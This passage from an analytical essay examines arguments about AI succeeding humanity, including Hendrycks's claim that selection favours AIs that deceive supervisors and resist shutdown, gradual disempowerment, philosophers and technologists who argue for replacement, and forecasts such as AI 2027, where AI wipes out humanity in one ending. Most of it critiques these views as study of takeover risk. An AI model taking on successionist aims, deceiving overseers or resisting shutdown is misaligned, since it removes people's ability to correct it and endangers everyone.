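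Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to lose that influence. In *Mind Children* (1988) he extrapolated from the growth of computing power to predict robots of human intelligence within about fifty years. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they would complete what he called a genetic takeover. He took the term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay crystals that copied themselves. In this account, the crystals helped to form organic molecules, which eventually could copy themselves without the clay. In Moravec's version, people correspond to the clay, and human culture passes from brains to machines.

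Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec cheerfully predicted that humanity had less than a hundred years left and suggested ways to speed up its departure. He was cheerful because he regarded the machines as children, and parents do not usually mind when their children outdo them. He also thought that some people might copy their own minds into machines, which would make the continuity more literal. Displacement could count as inheritance on this view, but the comparison with children assumes that machines would inherit people's values as well as their knowledge. Children share their parents' needs and most of their emotions, whereas a machine could learn everything people have written without caring about any of it.

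### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error from rewards, has given the forecast a more explicit form. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he argued in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
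3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He starts from the premise that the world has no consensus on how it should be run. That is true, but it doesn't follow that nobody can stop succession. Countries that agreed on very little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That case was easier, because industry had substitutes and nobody expected the chemicals to bring global power, so it shows only that divided countries sometimes manage to give up a harmful technology.

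The last step in Sutton's argument, from greater intelligence to power, is the weakest. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans seldom rule the rest, because power also depends on authority, allies and control of resources. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between intelligence and power. Sutton needs a reason to expect people to lose those other advantages too.

Even if AI succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to welcome it. Sutton argues separately that it would be acceptable. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him asking, about a future in which AI kills everyone, whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He told the magazine that biological extinction was not the point, because human understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading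 AI researcher, replied that people with such aims were playing dice with humanity's future and that the law should forbid it. The two disagree about which outcomes are acceptable as well as about risk.

### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that intelligence is not the only reason to expect AI to gain power. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must leave more copies than others.

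None of these conditions requires genes or living things. AI systems differ from one another, and traits can pass from one model to the next when developers adapt old models or train new ones on their output. Successful systems spread while others disappear. Hendrycks also argues that competition between companies and between armies will make the selection intense, and that selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system spread at the expense of others. Such traits might include deceiving a supervisor or becoming hard to switch off. Biologists explain much animal altruism by kinship or the exchange of favours, but AIs are not our relatives and may eventually need no favours from us. Hendrycks concludes that people could lose control to selfish AIs even if most developers meant well.

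AI systems that resist human oversight can become the majority if they keep even a small advantage in how many copies they leave. Suppose they start as 10% of the systems in use and leave 20% more copies than the others each generation. The ratio of resistant to cooperative systems starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 1.2 each generation, so 41% of systems are resistant after ten generations and 81% after twenty. If resistant systems instead leave 20% fewer copies than the others, their share falls to about 1% after ten generations.

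Which of these happens depends on who makes the copies and why, which Lewontin's conditions do not specify. At present developers and buyers decide which systems survive, and most of them do not want a product that resists instructions. Dogs evolved under similar conditions, and obedient dogs reproduced successfully. Selection also poorly describes an industry in which a few companies release a few major models a year, each the product of deliberate choices. The dozens of generations in the example would give those companies or a regulator plenty of time to notice the problem.

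Hendrycks can reply that the people who choose AI systems are also competing. If close supervision makes a system slower and more expensive, a company that insists on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. He can also reply that buyers can select only for what they can observe. A company that discards every system it catches deceiving people keeps the honest ones and any that deceive without being caught. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that human selection is imperfect, not that it favours selfish systems on balance.

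The natural selection argument would be much stronger in an economy where AIs ran companies, bought services from other AIs and decided which systems to copy. By then, people would already have handed over most decisions. So natural selection may explain how displacement could deepen once it had started, but it doesn't explain how displacement starts.

### Losing influence without a fight

AI could displace people without hating them. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane use the term "cognitive indifference" for a superintelligence that uses the planet's resources regardless of whether humans survive. That outcome requires a system powerful enough to act unchecked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower path that requires neither a dominant system nor a sudden leap in ability.

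They begin with the observation that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Elections and consumer choice give people open influence over institutions. People also have influence simply because nothing works without their cooperation. AI could remove that need in several areas at once:

| What institutions need | How the need gives people influence | What changes when AI can supply it |
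|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers can strike or leave | Employers lose little when they do |
| Taxes | Governments gain from healthy, educated workers | Most revenue comes from AI and its owners |
| Votes | Politicians must win people's support | The vote remains, but AI shapes what voters believe and officials rely less on the public |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse to carry out orders | Machines enforce orders instead |

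People could lose this influence through changes in who pays tax. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of it on wages. If companies replaced most of their staff with cheaper AI, wages would shrink and the state would have to raise the money from AI companies. Officials would then have more reason to spend on electricity for data centres than on schools, even if they had nothing against the public, because a power shortage would cost the treasury more than a shortage of graduates.

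Soldiers are the clearest example of people with influence that no constitution grants, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A force of autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless its designers had programmed it not to.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, their position weakens in the others. Today voters can restrain companies, and workers can bring down a government with a general strike. If companies no longer need workers, strikes stop being a check on the state. If companies finance the state and supply most of the information voters see, elections become a weaker check on companies. As AI writes more of what people read and keeps more of them company, culture may also change, with ideas spreading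 whether or not they are good for any human community. A company or country that refuses to hand decisions to AI may fall behind those that hand them over, so the process is hard to stop even after everyone has seen the problem. People's loss of influence might eventually become permanent.

This makes labour replacement a possible cause of succession, though the two are different. Pensioners do almost no paid work, yet they are among the best-protected groups in many democracies because they vote and own property. People whose jobs AI had taken could keep power in the same way. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and every democratic state so far has depended on human taxpayers and police. Their example shows that one part of a population can keep its influence when its work is no longer needed, but it is less reassuring about a population in which nobody's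 work is needed.

Another objection is that obedient AI systems could help people notice what they were losing and organise against it. That would help if everyone had assistants of similar quality that worked only for them. If a few companies or governments owned the best systems, the result might be rule by a small group of humans, which would be a disaster for everyone else but not succession. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case that most people would lose influence than that everyone would. For succession to follow, the owners would also have to hand over decisions, perhaps because they could no longer follow what their companies were doing.

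Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, expects people to remain useful and argues that AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because humans serve it so well. This would protect people only as long as they stayed useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but about 3 million in 1960, because farmers stopped breeding them after tractors and lorries took over their work. People, unlike horses, own things, make laws and decide for themselves whether to have children, so the comparison is limited, but it shows the risk of relying on usefulness alone.

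### The case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that succession would be good. Shiller starts from the principle that if people can give future generations a much better world by making a comparatively small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do so. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose. Such beings could have better lives than humans do, so he concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

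Most people who accept the principle are probably thinking of their grandchildren. Shiller applies "future generations" to anyone who comes later. This is consistent if welfare is all that matters, but it makes the principle less appealing.

Shiller's conclusion also requires replacement to be much better than coexistence. Suppose artificial beings produce twice as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If 100 units of resources yield 100 units of welfare when humans use them all, they yield 199 when humans use 1% and artificial beings use the rest, and 200 when artificial beings use them all. Ending the human species therefore adds about half a percent. On a crowded planet, humans would use a larger share and Shiller's case would be stronger. If civilisation spread beyond Earth, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, the gain from removing humans would almost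 disappear.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, cares about more than welfare. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people should be glad for it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries it like a torch, but AI might carry it much further and have experiences people cannot imagine. He thinks it would be a mistake to tie morality for ever to "23 chromosomes".

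Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes the case for succession seriously before rejecting it. He connects it to the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which divides life into three stages. Most organisms get both their bodies and their behaviour from evolution. Humans can also redesign their behaviour by learning. Machines could redesign their hardware as well. Shapiro thinks this account is unassailable on a material level, since nothing in physics or engineering requires humans to stay ahead. That supports a forecast about machines' abilities, but adaptability alone does not make a successor worthy, because a being that can redesign itself completely might become wiser or worse.

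### Whether the successors would be conscious

If AI systems have no experiences, they cannot have the better lives Shiller describes, and they cannot carry Faggella's torch after humans are gone. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes consciousness one of several conditions for accepting AI as a successor. According to the essay, human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and present AI has nothing like them. Another condition is that the AIs be distinct individuals, since many copies of one model working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation.

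The essay's condition about art and curiosity is harder to dismiss as a prejudice in favour of biology. An AI with almost any goal, even making paperclips, would study physics because physics helps it achieve that goal, but it might have no use for music. Intelligence could therefore spread across the universe without much of what makes human life worth continuing.

A defender of replacement might answer that if there is a 20% chance that the successors are conscious, and their lives would be six times as good as human lives, replacement has an expected value of 1.2 human lives for each one lost. But on the same assumptions, there is an 80% chance of a universe in which nobody experiences anything. Waiting would use up only a small part of the future, and researchers might learn a great deal about consciousness in the meantime. Since nobody can undo extinction, this uncertainty is a strong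 reason against replacement now. That reason would no longer apply if scientists could establish that an AI was conscious.

Uncertainty also creates the opposite risk, that people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who worries more about the consequences for humans, warns in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade governments to grant AI moral standing, which would then serve as a pretext for neglecting human needs. That could happen, but caring about a conscious AI doesn't require replacing humans, just as caring about cattle doesn't.

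### Consent and the interests of living people

Nobody has asked the eight billion people alive today whether they want AI to take humanity's place. A biologist at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that AI should control its own evolution and, by merging with humans, control ours too. The biologist also said that only a select group would make it through the transformation.

Defenders of succession can reply that no generation consents to its successors, since parents don't need other people's permission to have children who will one day run the country. But those children grow up under laws that also protect everyone else, and they take over gradually, as older people retire and die. A decision to end the human line, which a handful of companies might make, would bind everyone and could not be reversed.

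The polls suggest that the public would not give them permission. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. About 5% wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so the survey's wording calls for some caution. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a 2025 *Live Science* poll in which 46% of readers wanted to halt AI development because of existential risk, but readers who choose to answer an online poll are not a representative sample of the public. Neither poll included a question about replacement by a conscious and benevolent AI. Some people who fear a dangerous AI might accept a kind one, although a majority seems very unlikely to vote for human extinction.

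Living people also have an interest in not being killed. Torres describes Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, who wrote on X that humanity should build a worthy successor and "accept that fate" if it harvested the atoms in human bodies. Musk fired him. Shiller's principle does not support Druggan's view, because it applies only when existing people would lose comparatively little.

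In a peaceful version of succession, people would stop having children and live out their lives among the machines. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that even then the living would lose a great deal. Much of what people do, from cancer research to founding a family firm, makes sense to them partly because others will carry it on. A defender of replacement can answer that the machines would carry on this work, perhaps better. That answer fails for cancer research, since machines do not get cancer, but it works better for mathematics and astronomy.

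### Preferring one's own kind

In 2015 Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to protect humans from digital minds. The charge is that preferring one's own species is a prejudice, like racism, because a being's species has nothing to do with its moral worth.

*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, accepts and defends a preference for our actual descendants, rather than a better AI, to spread across the planets, even if they would do so more slowly and with less total welfare. The essay argues that a worthy AI successor would be worth building only as a last resort, if extinction were nearly certain. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel reaches a similar view for a different reason. She argues that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans could be worth less than their replacements.

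Samuel's claim that value is always value to someone is a weaker defence of humanity than she wants. The successors' lives would be valuable to the successors, and someone would still have to weigh that against the value of human lives to humans. Partiality is a better defence because it doesn't require human lives to be worth more. Parents may spend money on their own child even when it would do more good for a stranger's, and hardly anyone calls that prejudice, but they may not harm the stranger's child to benefit their own. By the same reasoning, people may decline to create beings that would displace them, but they may not do whatever they like to conscious AIs that already exist.

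Successionism does not require maximising a single quantity, such as intelligence or complexity, however absurd the result, although some critics attack successionists for wanting this. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone could prefer a world in which a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, replaced every human, without wanting to maximise anything. But the same commenter would not replace every forest on Earth with a wonderful new kind of forest, "since there is value in variety". If variety has value, that is also a reason not to replace every human.

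*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas spread because the danger from AI is painful to think about, and believing that replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well explain some of the appeal, and the resigned employee in Teslo's essay would fit this explanation. But it is not evidence that the belief is false, since true beliefs can also be comforting.

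### The dispute over "successionism"

Sigal Samuel's May 2026 Vox article helped to popularise the term "AI successionists" for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values. Samuel called the view highly influential and pointed to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström has also written about AI successionists.

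Some of the evidence for that influence is thin. Vox counts Sam Altman's remark to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", as a sign of support, though it reads more like a boast about speed. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier gives a more careful estimate, that few people hold the belief but they occupy positions of great influence.

In October, Torres (2026) objected in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "AI successionism" makes the problem look smaller than it is. AI successionists want to build new beings that displace humanity. Others reject that goal and want to become the new beings themselves, through enhancement or by uploading their minds, and these enhanced posthumans would then replace present humans. Torres regards both groups as "pro-extinctionist" and fears that readers will notice only the first. The complaint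 is partly unfair to Vox, whose article also describes transhumanists at the symposium who wanted some version of humanity to continue, but not its present form.

In May 2026, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recalls that in 2017 he wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman can sincerely oppose replacement by AI and still look forward to a future without people like those alive today.

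Musk used the same image on 5 October 2026, when he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In 2014 he had written that he hoped humans were not just a bootloader. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the new post as a call for AI to replace humanity, and Gary Marcus called it terrifying. A bootloader gives up control but stays on the disk, so the post is good evidence that Musk now regards a handover as a success, and weaker evidence that he wants people to die out.

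Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from then replacing humanity with it. People who want only the first hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans, who would still take up land and energy. On these grounds Torres lists Dario Amodei among the pro-extinctionists, although Amodei wrote only that uploading might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits and that it carries risks. This treats a prediction about what would follow from enhancement as a claim about what Amodei wants, when someone could hope for coexistence and be wrong about whether it would last.

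Posthumans might not leave ordinary humans even a small share of the world's resources, even if they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a man with $170 billion does not hand a stranger $77, although $77 is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Enhanced people might be more generous to relatives and old friends than an AI would be to strangers, but their grandchildren would have fewer such ties and no more need than an AI for ordinary humans as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

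## Which account implies which

People often combine the four accounts into one story. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a common version in which AI reaches human level and builds systems that surpass people, those systems quickly improve themselves, and from then on the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. This story includes a level of ability (superintelligence), a process (intelligence explosion), a loss of power (succession) and a limit on foresight (singularity). Each part may be likely, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

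### Four worlds in which only one account is true

Four accounts give twelve possible claims of the form "if this one is true, so is that one". A world in which only one account comes true refutes three of them, so four such worlds, one for each account, refute all twelve. These worlds only need to be possible, even if they are unlikely.

Suppose AI takes over much of the work of AI research. Progress runs at one and a half times its old pace in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third, so developers make six and a half years of progress in three. Then new ideas become too hard to find, and progress slows. By this point AI can program better than anyone but still cannot run a school. This was an intelligence explosion, because AI ability rose at an escalating rate for three years, but it ended short of superintelligence. Nobody merged with a machine, and people still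 govern. If a process must reach superintelligence to count as an explosion, then "explosions lead to superintelligence" is true only by definition.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model how strong such a loop would have to be to sustain itself. In their models, the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In a simplified example, 10% more AI ability yields 8% more research, and 10% more research yields 7.5% more ability. The product of the elasticities is 0.6, and growth needs a product of at least 1 to sustain itself. After an initial 10% gain in ability, each further gain is therefore smaller, and the total levels off at about 25%. They roughly estimate that today's loops are too weak for a self-sustaining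 acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also allow for AI that improves at AI research benchmarks but not at other valuable work, so even a strong loop might produce a narrow result.

Superintelligence could also arrive without the other three. Suppose a treaty bars AI systems from working on AI, and human engineers improve the systems step by step for sixty years, until the systems far exceed people in nearly every field. Governments license the systems, and the systems follow human instructions.

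Succession could come from AI no cleverer than an ordinary professional, provided it was cheap. Kulveit and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow many rules about it, while few such taxes or rules apply to AI. If taxes and benefits add 20% to a wage, an AI system that costs 10% more than the wage still saves the firm money. Firms, and later ministries, could hand decisions to such systems one at a time, until the systems control the budgets and people have no practical way to regain control.

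Merger could happen on its own. If AI stopped improving and surgeons spent the next century refining brain implants, most people would eventually think with the help of a machine, which would make them somewhat cleverer than their grandparents. Kurzweil's forecast does not fit this scenario, because people whose intelligence had grown a billionfold would be superintelligent by definition. But merger doesn't require growth on that scale.

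### Links that are likely but not certain

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. Many claims about how the four accounts are linked have the same problem, because each link depends on a premise that could be false.

An explosion probably leads to superintelligence if returns to research hold up well past human level and if skill at AI research carries over to other fields. The reverse implication is somewhat stronger. A system that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything should exceed them at AI research too, so it would probably start an explosion if people let it do that work and there was still much to discover. In a note to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI. He expects the effect on the world to be smaller than people imagine, because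 factors other than intelligence will limit it.

The common inference that an explosion would leave too little time for merger depends on AI speeding up its own improvement more than it speeds up brain science. That is plausible, given how long clinical trials take. Amodei gives the inference some support, since he thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably more than five to ten years away even after powerful AI arrives. However, he also expects AI to speed up neuroscience about tenfold, which would cut the century that Hanson allows for uploading to ten years, so an explosion would shorten the wait for merger too. Even if AI improved itself faster than it advanced brain science, merger might still happen later, with people joining machines that were already far more capable than they were.

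Superintelligence implies succession only with a further premise about goals and another about power. The usual premise about goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller traces the opposing view, that greater intelligence brings better morals, to Kantian ethics. If that view is right, people have less reason to fear a superintelligence, but a benevolent one might still end up ruling, perhaps because it would rule more wisely than people do. The Kantian view is therefore a better objection to the prediction of catastrophe than to the prediction of succession.

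A sequence of steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, should give the whole sequence only about a 41% chance. But that figure covers only one route to succession, and cheap human-level AI is another.

### Three published scenarios

The table compares the four accounts on the four questions that separate them. It also includes three scenarios that fill in most of the entries the accounts leave open.

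| | What drives the change? | Who is most capable afterwards? | What becomes of humans? | How much can people foresee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI improving AI | AI, perhaps only in some fields | Open | The direction, but hardly the pace |
| Singularity (Kurzweil's sense) | Many technologies together | Humans merged with machines | They become part of what follows | A good deal, from trends |
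| Superintelligence | Open | An intellect far above the human | Open | Open |
| Succession | Open | Usually AI | They lose their place as holders of power | Open |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI doing research in many fields | AI | Long, healthy lives, with an uncertain economic role | The general scale of progress, not the details |
| *The Age of Em* | Cheap copies of human minds | The copies | They retire, rich as a group | A good deal, from existing science |
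| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Competition to use AI in place of people | AI | They lose influence, perhaps for good | Where incentives lead, if nobody changes them |

Amodei's 2024 essay describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a powerful AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thinks cleverer researchers would make discoveries like CRISPR gene editing much sooner, so he rejects the view that extra intelligence would add little. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He also rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days, which he calls "the Singularity", because hardware takes time to build and cells take time to grow. He is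 very sceptical that AI could fit a century of biological progress into one year, since many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

The essay's happy entry under "What becomes of humans?" is an assumption, since Amodei set out to describe a world in which everything goes right. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on his darker sequel, in which he worries that governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate the risks. Even the optimistic essay comes close to describing succession. Amodei expects AI eventually to become so cheap and effective that the present economic system no longer makes sense. One replacement he considers is an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think deserves reward, a judgement ultimately derived from human values. People could be very comfortable in such an economy but have little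 say over it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a world in which uploaded minds, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), do most of the work. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares uploading to running an old program on a new computer by making the new machine imitate the old one. Nobody has to understand the program to do this, and uploading doesn't require self-improving AI either. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times.

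Hanson thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks, compared with about every 23 years at today's growth of about 3% a year. A critic at Econlib (2016) replied that even monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the evidence for it. Monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times as large in a year. Copying ems would remove the shortage of skilled workers but not the need for chips, electricity and buildings, so the forecast depends mainly on how fast ems could produce those.

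In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says all humans would soon have to retire but would be rich as a group. Someone who owned nothing might get no share of that wealth. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Hanson expects ems typically to run at 1,000 times human speed, so one calendar year would give them a thousand years to change their minds. The book describes merger by copying and the replacement of human workers. Whether it also describes succession depends on whether a copy of a person counts as human.

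Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 20%, they become twice as rich. Amodei's good future might produce the same statistics. In the absolute version, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until many people can't afford them. Either version could come sooner because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace soon.

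The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke upheaval, possibly before the AI exists. Resistance might fail because of the competition and corporate influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they don't show that it would fail everywhere. Jedlička's objection makes succession by this route less certain, though conflict could also make succession more likely, for example if rival states gave AI control of their armed forces.

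### Sorting people by the outcome they expect

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, groups experts into three doctrines by the outcome they predict. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence can easily defeat all rivals. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or permanently loses power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or nearly all human work, but states and the economy survive, and people still take part at least as owners and consumers. "Replacement" here means the replacement of labour, so it is almost the opposite of succession.

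In this scheme, people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about the speed and power of AI. They differ on whether its operators can control it, so evidence about alignment could move someone from one doctrine to the other. States that hold different doctrines might also misjudge each other. A government that expects dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, and a government that expects only replacement would see those measures as needless provocation.

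However, the scheme doesn't show how each outcome would come about. Amadori and colleagues put the gradual handover of decisions under extinction. They discuss the "intelligence curse" under replacement. This is Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that states which draw their wealth from AI would have less reason to educate their people or respect their freedom. Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same argument about states, but their paper appears under extinction. The scheme does not include merger.

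Amodei is just as hard to place. Amadori and colleagues use *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the replacement doctrine, which they define partly by the belief that AI will not produce scientific breakthroughs on its own, but Amodei predicts many such breakthroughs. They also cite him in their account of dominance, and under extinction they list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which covers catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse. They admit that not all experts fit one category and that some who mainly expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe. This is a serious limitation of the categories, because someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe may want very different precautions from someone who sees none.

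In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), Zweibelson (2026) sorts people into "boomers, doomers, and groomers." Boomers expect AI to remain a useful tool under human control. Doomers expect a catastrophe. Groomers think nobody can stop AGI, but careful preparation could bring enormous prosperity. The labels may help military officers notice that they are boomers by habit, since much military theory assumes that new weapons change how people fight but not the nature of war.

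These tribes overlap because they answer different questions. Boomers forecast what AI will be able to do, doomers forecast how it will turn out, and groomers also hold a view about what to do. Someone could fear the worst outcome and still favour careful preparation, and Zweibelson says that Elon Musk plays both sides. Zweibelson's doomers also include both people who fear that an authoritarian state will win the race to AGI, which is a reason to race, and people who fear the AGI itself, which is a reason to stop.

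Thinking in tribes can also lead people to mistake an average probability for a share of experts. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three on average. Zweibelson reports that one in three of the experts believed in a doomer outcome, but with that average, every one of them could have thought a good outcome more likely.

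More seriously, Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. When he quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that building artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, he inserts "AGI" in brackets after "superintelligence", so the warning seems to apply to human-level AI too. Later he says that the step from AGI to a superintelligence that runs a whole society might take less than a year, which makes sense only if the two differ. He also discusses using weaker, trusted AI models to guard against stronger ones, which developers could do only if they had time to study the weaker models first. A year or more between AGI and superintelligence would also give governments time to test systems, negotiate with rivals and pass emergency laws. If AGI were already superintelligence, governments would have to do all of that before AGI arrived.

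## What each account forecasts, and what has been measured

Forecasts of advanced AI are easy to misread because forecasters predict different events. People who expect an intelligence explosion forecast when AI will take over AI research. Kurzweil forecasts when minds will merge with machines, and most surveys ask when AI will match people at their jobs. A date for one of these events is little help in predicting the others without an assumption about how they are linked.

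### Early forecasts

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His definition requires superiority at every intellectual activity, which the computers of 2000 clearly lacked.

Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that ends in about four years. An AI that exceeds people only at mathematics and code would not fulfil this forecast, because he meant intelligence so far beyond ours that the future becomes unforeseeable.

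Kurzweil made two forecasts that people often confuse. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, when people multiply their intelligence by merging with machines, in 2045. He tied the first to the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass by 2029, with three judges who could each question it for two hours. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an easier, five-minute version in 2025, and judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona. Kurzweil could well win his bet, but that would do little to support the 2045 forecast, which depends on brain nanobots that nobody has built.

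For a long time, experts' forecasts were more cautious than Kurzweil's. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 100 of 123 participants said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of the 549 people invited answered. They asked respondents when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081 because a few people chose very late years, which the form allowed up to 5000.

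They next asked how likely it was that superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would follow such AI within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%, but only 5% and 50% among the most-cited researchers. The two-year figure comes closest to a forecast of an intelligence explosion, and few respondents expected one that fast. The thirty-year figure is harder to interpret, because human engineers might get from human-level AI to superintelligence in that time without an explosion.

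### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In this scenario, AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. Developers slow down in one of the two endings, but in the other they race on, and around 2030 the AI wipes out humanity to make room for its own infrastructure. The second ending therefore combines an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and succession in one sequence.

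The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year, while its medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each later year a little less, 2027 is the most likely year even though the forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive after it.

In December 2025 the group adopted later dates. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, and the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. About three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off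 all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one.

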